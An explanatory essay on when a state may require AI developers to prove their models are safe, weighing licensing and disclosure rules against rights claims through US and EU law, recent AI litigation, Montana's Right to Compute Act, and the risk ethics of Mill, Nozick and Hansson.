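# When may a state make AI developers prove they are safe? Safety requirements and the right to develop technology

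## The question and how to judge it

Safety requirements for AI developers are duties that a state places on private companies to reduce the danger their AI models pose to other people. They range from a duty to supply information to a prohibition. Governments have begun to adopt them, but developers and their defenders object that people have a right to research, build and release technology, and that the state must justify any interference with that right. The dispute draws on constitutional law, political philosophy and the record of other dangerous industries.

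Suppose a company, Ardley, has rented a data centre, gathered its data and scheduled a four-month training run for a new AI model. A week before the start, a government office forbids Ardley to begin until the company shows that thieves could not copy the model and that the model could not act outside Ardley's control. Ardley objects that it has hurt nobody and that the office wants proof about a model that does not yet exist. The office replies that proof may come too late once the model exists.

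Ardley is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The scheduled computation is a training run, a long process in which computers use data to adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model.

Release means letting outsiders use a model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer users' requests over the internet. Sam Altman (2023) described this arrangement at OpenAI, the company he runs, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. A developer can also publish the weights (open release), but then has no practical way to recall them. Weights sometimes spread without the developer's consent. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* that Meta offered researchers access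 to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. They add that weights can be stolen before any release, which is why the office in the Ardley case wants to act before training starts.

### From notice to prohibition

The order to Ardley is among the stricter requirements a state could impose. Anderljung and colleagues describe most of the range, and several of the requirements have familiar counterparts in other industries.

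1. Notify: the developer tells the state that it plans a large training run, or that a serious accident has happened.
2. Disclose: the developer publishes, or gives a regulator, information about its models and how it builds them, much as listed companies report their finances.
3. Submit to audit: outside examiners check the developer against an established safety standard.
4. Obtain approval for a model: the developer may not train or release a particular model until a regulator agrees, as with a new drug.
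5. Hold a licence as a company: the developer may not do this kind of work without a permission that the state can withdraw, as with a bank.
6. Stop: the developer may not go ahead, whatever it can show.

The biggest change comes between audit and approval. A developer that must notify, disclose or submit to audit may keep working unless the state finds fault, while one that needs approval or a licence must wait until it has shown what the state requires. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and under approval or licensing that is the developer.

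A requirement's place on the ladder is only a rough guide to how much it burdens a developer. A company licence may be lighter than approval for each model if the holder can train ten models without asking again. A duty to publish may harm a developer more than a confidential audit if rivals learn its trade secrets. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that sensitive information about models must not reach hostile actors, which is a reason to limit even the duties near the bottom that seem mild.

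### Two senses of "legitimate"

Someone who asks whether the order to Ardley is legitimate may be asking about its content, that is, whether there are reasons that justify it to the people it binds, including Ardley. Or they may be asking whether the office that issued it is entitled to give such an order and followed a fair procedure.

Political philosophers have long argued over how legitimacy relates to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys theories of public reason, on which the state may coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable persons can share. It also covers theories of participation, on which a decision is legitimate only if everyone relevant could take part in it as an equal. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, though just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit separates the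 two further, arguing that a state may be illegitimate even if the order it imposes is perfectly just, because it imposed that order in the wrong way.

A British case shows that the questions can have different answers. In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down on two grounds in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The judges found the order disproportionate by five to four, because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that came with banking in general. They found the procedure unfair by six to three, because the Treasury gave the bank no notice and no chance to reply. Lord Neuberger and Lord Dyson thought the order proportionate but the procedure unfair, while Lord Carnwath thought the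 reverse.

Public support does not settle either question. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" descriptively, for a regime whose members believe in it, and polls measure something similar. *Support for Licensing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, cites polling in which 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. This is evidence of what people would accept, but a majority can accept an unfair burden on a few companies or a danger that falls mostly on others.

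Whether a policy is wise is a separate question from whether the state has the right to adopt it. A legislature with full authority and respectable reasons can still pass a rule that does more harm than good, for example by burdening AI safety research. Conversely, an official might close a factory the day before it would have exploded, but have no legal power to do so. The two questions overlap, since a requirement that does nothing for safety is both unwise and hard to justify to those who must meet it. But showing only that a better policy was available does not show that the state had no right to choose this one.

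### Rights that can yield, and conditions on using them

An absolute right holds against every public reason, however strong. The usual example is the right not to be tortured. Most rights are weaker, and the state may limit them if it gives a good justification. Freedom of speech in the United States is among the best-protected rights anywhere, yet the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) that the principle behind it "is not absolute". If Ardley has a right to develop technology and it is of this weaker kind, proving that it exists still leaves open whether the state can justify limiting it.

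It also matters whether the state bans an activity or allows it for anyone who meets a condition. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires certain pornographic websites to check that their visitors are adults. The Court held that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age. It distinguished the Texas law from earlier laws that had kept the material from adults as well as children.

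The ruling is a weak basis for any general doctrine of conditions. Three justices dissented, and the *Harvard Law Review*'s note on the case, *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, describes the ruling as a departure from clear precedent. According to the note, its impact is limited because no other kind of content is protected for adults but unprotected for minors.

Conditions can also amount to bans. Most adults can meet an age requirement by showing a card, but if no company in the world could show what the office asks of Ardley, the order would in effect ban the training run, and the state would have to justify it as a ban. The same is true if the office can leave an application undecided for years.

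### How courts test a restriction

Courts in Britain, Canada and many other countries judge restrictions on rights by a test called proportionality. The UK Human Rights Blog, in *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), traces it to a Canadian judgment of 1986, *R v Oakes*, and quotes the four steps in which Lord Reed restated it in *Bank Mellat*. A judge asks:

1. whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right;
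2. whether the measure has a rational connection to the aim;
3. whether the state could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim;
4. whether the gain outweighs the severity of the effects on the people whose rights the measure limits.

Suppose a town bans all music in its main square because residents cannot sleep. The ban passes the first step because sleep is important enough to justify some limit on musicians. If the noise comes from delivery lorries, the ban fails the second step because it has no rational connection to its aim. If the musicians are the cause, a ban at all hours fails the third step, because a ban after ten at night would probably let people sleep. A volume limit that left half the street awake would not count as an alternative, since the milder measure has to work. If only a total ban would work, the town must still weigh the residents'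 sleep against the musicians' living and their freedom of expression.

Ardley could borrow an argument from Bank Mellat. If six rival companies plan training runs just like Ardley's, they all pose the same danger, and an order against Ardley alone removes little of it. The argument would not be certain to succeed, because four of the nine judges in Bank Mellat thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude on national security and had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks out.

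In American courts, by contrast, a judge first decides what class of law is in dispute, and that class determines how much the state must show. In cases about speech, the U.S. Supreme Court recognises three levels of review.

| Level of review | Which laws | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, or touch no fundamental right | Some reasonably conceivable set of facts could give the law a rational basis |
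| Intermediate scrutiny | Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally, or without regard to its content | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that target protected speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest |

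The level of scrutiny a court chooses often decides the result. In *Paxton* the trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the Texas law, partly because parents could install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, noting that this level does not require a state to pick the least restrictive means. It is unclear which level would apply to a rule about training runs. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that when a law mainly regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, the Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a standard close to rational basis. Much of an American case about Ardley would therefore depend on whether training a model is speech, conduct or a mixture of both.

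### How licensing became a live proposal

Licensing frontier developers became a prominent idea in 2023. In a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Altman urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposes an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He had future systems in mind and said that existing models did not need such a scheme. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, wanted developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe enough, before they could get a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she granted that some tools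 might need a licence. According to the Center for AI Policy, Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month, including advance notice of large training runs. In July Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out how licences for release and for development might work. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests potential for large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate, and they cautioned that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. That caution also applies to the proposal's own backers, because the support of two large companies gave it weight in Washington but cannot justify a licence requirement to a smaller rival that did not ask for one.

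### The order of the steps

It is easier to judge Ardley, or a real statute, by taking the questions in a set order, because each answer narrows the next question. The first question is what right the developer claims and how strong that right is. The second is how much danger everyone else has to accept from other people's work. If that danger gives the state a reason to act, the third is whether a right may depend on proof of competence at all. The last step is to look at evidence from five hazardous industries on what licensing achieved there and what its drawbacks were.

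Requiring proof is fair only if somebody can supply it, so the next question is what an AI developer can show about its own safety. Research and training may deserve different treatment from release, since they expose outsiders to danger in different ways. Once these questions are answered, a legislator or judge can look for the least restrictive requirement that works. The last question is who may impose it, and by what procedure.

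## Which right the developer can claim

Neither the US Constitution nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions a right to develop technology. Ardley's lawyers would have to argue that a right courts already recognise covers the training run, or find a statute that creates a new one. The choice of right matters most in American courts, which review limits on trade far more leniently than limits on speech.

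### Property and trade

Ardley's most obvious complaint is economic. It has paid for computing time and data and wants to carry on its business. The U.S. Supreme Court was receptive to such complaints in the early twentieth century. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours for interfering with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. The Court abandoned that approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women, and since then it has required only that ordinary economic rules have a rational basis.

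*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how little a state must show under rational-basis review. An Oklahoma law stopped opticians from putting old lenses into new frames unless the customer had a prescription. The Court accepted that the law might often be needless and wasteful, but upheld it because the legislature could have had a reason, such as encouraging people to have their eyes examined. Oklahoma did not have to prove that this was its actual reason.

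Challengers occasionally win. Louisiana once allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets, which barred the monks of Saint Joseph Abbey from selling the wooden ones they made. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a federal appeals court found no rational link between the rule and the health or protection of customers, and held that shielding an industry from competition was not a sufficient purpose by itself. Other appeals courts disagree on the second point. A small AI company could use the monks' argument against a licence that only kept it out of the market, but the argument would not help Ardley against an order about theft and loss of control, because any judge could see a plausible safety purpose for such an order.

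Companies can invoke these protections too. American courts treat a company as a "person" whose property the state may not take without due process, or for public use without compensation. An order to delay a training run would be hard to call a taking, because Ardley would keep its data and computers. Forced publication of its trade secrets would be closer to one. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could own its safety data as a trade secret, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had no such claim for data it submitted knowing the government might disclose them. Even if Ardley won a claim, it would usually receive money and still have to meet the requirement.

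Article 16 of the EU Charter recognises "the freedom to conduct a business" in accordance with EU law and national laws and practices, and companies regularly rely on it. Under Article 52, any limit on this freedom must be provided for by law, respect its essence and be proportionate. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law.

The reference to "laws and practices" weakens Article 16. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to football matches, and an EU directive obliged it to let rivals use short extracts for little more than the cost of access to the signal. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive and said that public authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways. But a court can still strike down a badly designed permit requirement under Article 16. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court accepted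 that a state could in principle let a minister block mass redundancies, but it rejected the Greek law that did so because the criteria were so vague that employers could not know when the minister would refuse. Ardley could make the same complaint if the office never said what level of security would satisfy it.

Neither system gives a company the right to enter a hazardous trade without permission. American courts have accepted licences for doctors since *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), and banks on both continents need a licence before they open. A well-drafted order to Ardley would almost certainly survive a challenge based only on the right to enter a trade in the United States, and would probably survive one in the EU if the office could show that no milder measure would be enough.

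### Encryption code as speech

Developers have a better chance of strict review if they can show that a safety requirement restricts expression. The case they cite most often concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish when he was a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him in 1992 that the program counted as a munition, so he would need a licence to export it, and that posting it on the internet counted as export.

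Bernstein sued, and a federal district court in California ruled for him three times. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech. In December she held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech before it happens unless an official permits it. The government then moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department under new rules, and in 1997 she held that those were a prior restraint too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and it objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

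That opinion has no force today. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. The court dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. He was free to publish, but no appeals court ruling in his favour survives, and a district court's opinions do not bind other judges.

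Two other appeals court rulings on code still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did when run. On that reasoning, the state may regulate what a program does more freely than the ideas a reader could take from it.

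Model weights fit this case law poorly. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read. Salib (2024) points out in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that no human writes a model's weights and that they are too complex for anyone to interpret. A company that publishes its weights could answer that researchers study and learn from them, which is a reasonable argument for some protection of open release. This argument helps Ardley less, because it has published nothing. The office's order stops Ardley from running a computation, but its staff may still write, publish and argue about how to build AI.

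### Whose speech is a model's output?

A developer could also argue that a model's outputs are speech, so that a limit on training or release is a limit on future speech. Many safety rules are open to this argument because they depend on outputs. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, explains that a regulator cannot write a rule requiring safe weights because nobody can read them. The regulator has to let the developer train the model, examine its outputs, and attach legal consequences to them, which might range from a charge for each bad output to a ban on release. He adds that the rule must cover even mildly dangerous outputs. If a model explains how to make tear gas, its safeguards are weak, and users may later get more dangerous outputs from it.

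If outputs were protected speech, courts would apply their strictest tests to such rules, and Salib expects the most effective rules would struggle to pass. He argues that outputs are not protected because no holder of First Amendment rights communicates through them. The developer builds a system that can express almost anything, including opinions that its staff would reject, and cannot predict what it will answer. The user asks a question because they do not have the answer. The model has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company cannot acquire a right in words that none of them spoke.

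Salib still gives AI outputs some protection. People have an interest in hearing speech even when the speaker has no rights, and in using AI as a tool for their own writing. He puts both interests in an outer zone of the First Amendment, where courts apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

The opposing case is based on the listener's rights. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) cites eight Supreme Court cases to argue that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the post office hold a Chinese political magazine until the addressee returned a card confirming that he wanted it. The Court found even this small condition unconstitutional. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop,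 because he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. By the same reasoning, in Barthold's view, a state that frightens an AI company into restricting its model's output has censored the people who use the model.

Barthold also claims a right for the developer. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a company may be exercising editorial judgement when it selects and arranges other people's speech. Barthold argues that an AI company does something similar when it chooses training data, decides what aims to train into the model and sets limits on what it will answer. The concern behind the doctrine is that, if outputs had no protection, officials could require a model to avoid an awkward episode in history or to weaken a petition, and could quietly change its answers for millions of people at once.

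The two authors agree that users have a constitutional interest in what an AI model tells them, but disagree about how much weight it deserves. *Lamont* supports Barthold's position because the material came from a foreign publisher and the Court relied on the reader's rights. But in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court accepted that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person and still let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold considers that case a draw. No appeals court has decided the question for AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's words were speech, in a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The parties later settled.

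Barthold's theory would help a developer most against a rule that forbids particular answers or dictates what goes into the training data. It would help much less against a requirement to guard the weights from thieves, because that requirement applies in the same way whatever the model outputs. The order to Ardley includes a requirement of each kind. Proving that the weights are secure from theft is a matter of locks and passwords. But to prove that the model cannot act outside the company's control, Ardley might have to train it differently, and Barthold would probably call how to train it an editorial choice.

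### The fight over compelled disclosure

Duties to disclose raise the expression claim in another way, because they compel a company to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer bought it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the tests a court might apply to such laws.

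- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when the state tells someone what to say, and laws rarely pass it.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test covers commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most survive.

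On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models, for instance by checking whether a model was trained on medical data. He thought they might meet the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied the middle test, *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence its model's opinions. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and he traced the remark about biased data that xAI relied on to a labour federation that had backed the bill. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end,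 but not a likelihood.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed and asked for strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (2026) reports that California wants the most lenient review, described as rational basis. SpaceXAI also argues that the law is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supported California on behalf of users, arguing that the public cannot make informed decisions while the companies control all information about how their systems work. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The judges did not rule at the hearing, and their questions may not predict the outcome.

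A decision the same court issued nine days earlier may matter more for safety requirements. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes the court's two-to-one ruling on California's climate reporting laws. Companies must still report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. That duty passed intermediate scrutiny because it covers facts relevant to investors. The court applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report climate-related financial risks, because this requires predictions and subjective judgements, and found the duty probably unconstitutional. It reached the same result for emissions by suppliers and customers, which it considered too remote from the company's own business.

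Some AI safety laws require developers to disclose both facts and judgements. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. A company can report as fact how many intruders got into its servers last year, but it can only predict the chance that a model will escape its control. Companies will compare a duty to publish such a prediction with the climate-risk reports that the court rejected. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. If courts follow this reasoning, a duty to publish a risk assessment could face tougher review than a duty to lock the server room, although publishing is usually the lighter burden.

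### The right to compute

Some American legislators have tried to give developers a stronger claim by statute. Montana became the first state to do so on 17 April 2025, when its governor signed SB 212, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025). The act declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. State and local restrictions on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", a standard close to the strict scrutiny that courts apply to censorship. The act applies this standard to any hardware, software or infrastructure that helps with computation, and the restrictions it covers expressly include tests and permits.

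The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It lists four examples:

- making critical infrastructure run by AI adopt a risk management policy;
- acting against fraud and deception;
- protecting people from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- dealing with nuisances from data centres.

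The list omits theft of model weights and loss of control, but it is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges warnings from industry leaders that some uses of powerful computing may threaten public safety. If a Montana office had given the order to Ardley, a court could well accept the order's aim. The dispute would then be over whether an audit or a security standard would have achieved that aim.

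How much the act adds depends partly on the grammar of its key sentence, which refers to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the quoted words describe every restriction on computing, all of them must pass the strict test. If the words set a condition, a developer must first show that a restriction infringes one of these older rights, so the act adds much less. The text also leaves unclear who holds the right. It refers to citizens, but it protects private ownership and use in general and does not exclude companies.

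The *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for state politicians. Its wording is almost the same as that of Montana's law, but it leaves out the requirement that operators of AI-run infrastructure write a risk management policy. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank that wants Michigan to copy Montana, says the Montana law also requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but the enacted text contains neither.

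Other states have been slower to act. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill, HB 1124, by voice vote in March 2026, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill went to further study after a Senate vote in May and did not become law. An Idaho measure failed in committee. By early 2026, Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings and South Carolina's had just been introduced.

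Supporters say these laws protect rights people already have, now that so much property and expression depends on computers. ALEC emphasises that the burden of proof moves from the citizen to the government, which must justify a restriction before it takes effect. In effect, the laws exempt computing from the lenient review that courts have applied to restrictions on other trades since 1937. Reason Foundation, in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026), adds that innovators would have a way to challenge excessive rules. Supporters also say the public would still be protected, since fraud and harassment remain illegal and the state can still regulate if it shows the need.

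Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* expect large corporations to benefit most, because the laws make it harder for states and towns to control AI projects. The laws' broad wording supports this prediction, since a data centre is as much a computational resource as a student's laptop. It is also hard to explain why a data centre should have a stronger right against safety rules than a chemical plant. Computing's link with speech explains part of the difference, but Montana's act protects all lawful computing, including computing unrelated to expression.

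An ordinary statute cannot bind the legislature that passed it. Montana's act covers future laws as well as regulations, but a later legislature can repeal it, make an exception or pass a conflicting law, and courts normally give effect to the later statute. The act's finding that the state constitution already contains a right to compute does not change this, because courts decide what the constitution means. The act is also weak because it protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful.

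The act does bind state agencies, counties and cities, which cannot repeal it, and judges may rely on it to read an ambiguous later law in a developer's favour. It does not protect developers from federal requirements. Only a constitutional amendment could bind the legislature itself, and Citizens Count's *CACR 6 (2025)* describes one that some New Hampshire legislators proposed.

### The presumption of liberty

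All these legal claims rest on the moral idea that people may do as they like unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he added that the burden of proof lies with those who want a restriction.

Mill's presumption gives Ardley limited support, because Mill thought that trade affects other people and so falls within society's jurisdiction. He defended free trade for its good results, and he thought that rules to prevent adulterated goods or protect workers raised no question of individual liberty. He also held that an act falls outside the sphere of liberty when it causes damage to others or a definite risk of it.

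Mill was nevertheless suspicious of preventive rules, because almost any freedom could be used to cause harm, which would give officials a pretext to restrict it. His example was the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses as well as criminal ones. He accepted rules requiring sellers to label the bottle and record who bought what and why. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, since it would make the poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He therefore preferred notification and disclosure to prior approval, but his example was a product that can kill only a few people at a time.

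Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied a similar presumption to technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He warned that policy built around the worst case prevents the best outcomes. His main example was the commercial internet, which grew in the 1990s under an American policy of leaving it largely alone. According to Gizmodo, Thierer hoped that other states would follow Montana's law "to counter the fear-based narratives".

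Thierer's argument is most persuasive where mistakes are visible and the law can correct them. A bad website can be fixed or closed, and regulators learn from the failure which rule they need. The argument is weaker where the first serious mistake cannot be undone, as when someone copies the weights of a dangerous model. Thierer accepts precaution where the harm is demonstrably catastrophic and irreversible, so his disagreement with the office in the Ardley case would be mainly about evidence. His default is also a recommendation to lawmakers, so no court would strike down a statute for departing from it.

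Both writers give weight to the people who would use the product. Mill thought that when the state makes a commodity hard to obtain, it wrongs the buyer more than the seller. Barthold likewise appeals to users' constitutional right to receive information. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Virginia State Pharmacy Board* (1976), when it ruled for consumers who had challenged a ban on advertising drug prices. A patient whose life might be saved by a drug that AI helped to find has more at stake when a training run is delayed than Ardley's shareholders do. The people who would benefit rarely appear in court or before a legislature, because nobody yet knows who they are.

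Their interest should count in judging any safety requirement, but Ardley cannot claim all of it as its own. A new model would also endanger many of the people it would benefit, and they have not appointed Ardley to decide for them. How much they lose also depends on the requirement. They lose far less from a hold of a few weeks while the company improves its security than from a permanent ban, and they lose little if another company offers a similar model in the meantime. Some benefits do not depend on frontier developers. Salib cites the discovery of an antibiotic against a dangerous hospital bacterium as an example of what AI can do for people, but the researchers found it with a specialised model that no rule about frontier training runs would have covered.

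| Ground | Who holds the right | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Property and trade (US) | People and companies | A conceivable rational basis, with compensation if it takes property |
| Freedom to conduct a business (EU, Article 16) | People and companies | A basis in law, respect for the essence of the freedom, and proportionality |
| Expression: publishing source code | Whoever publishes it | Usually intermediate scrutiny if the rule targets what the code does; strict scrutiny if it targets the ideas |
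| Expression: AI outputs | Disputed: developers and users (Barthold), or users only (Salib) | Strict scrutiny for rules about content (Barthold); intermediate scrutiny or less (Salib) |
| Expression: compelled disclosure | The company that must publish | Intermediate scrutiny so far in *X.AI v. Bonta*; strict scrutiny is likely if the law demands predictions or opinions |
| Right to compute (Montana) | Private owners and users, apparently including companies | A compelling interest that nothing less restrictive would serve; no protection against federal law or a later state statute |
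| Presumption of liberty | Individuals, including those who would use the technology | A good public reason, above all preventing harm to others; courts do not enforce it by itself |

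## How much danger others must accept

Mill thought society could use force to prevent harm to others, and harm is easy to identify once a factory has poisoned a river. The case against Ardley, which has caused no such harm, is that its training run would expose other people to a chance of harm. Philosophers call this risk imposition. Most of the people exposed have never heard of the company and have not agreed to take the risk.

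Consent would settle the matter if Ardley could get it. A test pilot accepts danger for pay, and a patient in a drug trial signs a form after a doctor has explained the risks. But if thieves could use Ardley's model to disable power grids or make a virus, the company would need permission from nearly everyone on earth, and any one of them could stop it by refusing. A rule that nobody may impose risk without consent would also forbid flying aircraft over houses. The opposite rule, that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes harm, would imply that a man who fires a rifle into a crowd and hits nobody has wronged nobody.

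Philosophers have not agreed on a rule between these extremes. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have produced only sketches. Two of the best known are by Robert Nozick, an American libertarian, and Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk.

### Nozick's dilemma

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, found that strong rights make risk harder to deal with. This makes libertarians, who think the state may do little except protect people's rights, less natural allies for Ardley than they might seem. If you have a right that nobody breaks your arm, it is unclear whether you also have a right that nobody takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it. If every such chance violates your right, nobody may drive a car, dig a mine or light a stove. If only a large enough chance violates it, someone must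 decide how large, and that number can't be derived from the idea of a right.

Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. This works well enough for harms like broken windows. It works badly for harms that people dread, because everyone fears them but only the victims are compensated, and it fails for death, because the dead cannot be compensated.

Compensation would therefore cover some AI accidents and not others. If a model damages a company's servers, its developer can pay for the repairs, and the state can require insurance to make sure the money is available. If a model helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, even £100,000 for each death would come to £100 billion, and none of it could compensate the people who died. On Nozick's reasoning, the state has little ground to prohibit a model whose worst accident would only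 require repairs, but a much better ground to restrict one that could cause harm nobody could compensate for.

Nozick added that the public can owe compensation to people it prohibits from doing something risky. If it stops a man with epilepsy from driving, although he might never have had an accident, it should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by helping with his taxi fares. The same idea supports Nozick's argument for a minimal state. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought people who enforce their own rights expose their neighbours to open conflict and the fear of it, so a dominant protection agency may stop them if it compensates them.

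Ardley might ask for compensation on the same principle if the office delays its training run, but its claim would be weaker than the driver's. Nozick had in mind activities that nearly everyone does and needs for an ordinary life, and he did not think the public owed anything to someone it stopped from playing Russian roulette on others. Training a frontier model is far more useful than Russian roulette, but a company temporarily barred from it is no worse off than almost every other company.

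### Hansson's equitable system

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to any risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He does not think a large total benefit is enough to override it, because one group might get the benefit while another bears the danger. He argues that exposing a person to risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

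Road traffic is the simplest example. Other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too and endanger them, and both sides are better off than if nobody could drive. The risks people exchange need not come from the same activity. Someone who lives near a chemical works may benefit from medicines made at a factory elsewhere, while the people near that factory benefit from the chemicals.

A developer can make a good case under this criterion. A rice farmer in Bangladesh who never uses an AI model may still benefit from a vaccine or a flood forecast that AI helped to produce. People in societies that allowed risky inventions have also become richer and healthier over the long run, including those who invented nothing. The developer can argue that AI belongs to this wider system, and that nobody should judge a single training run apart from it.

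The objection is that the exchange is unequal. The farmer cannot impose a comparable danger on Ardley, a few companies decide how much risk to take, and their owners collect much of the profit. The possibility of someday receiving a vaccine also benefits the farmer less than actually receiving one.

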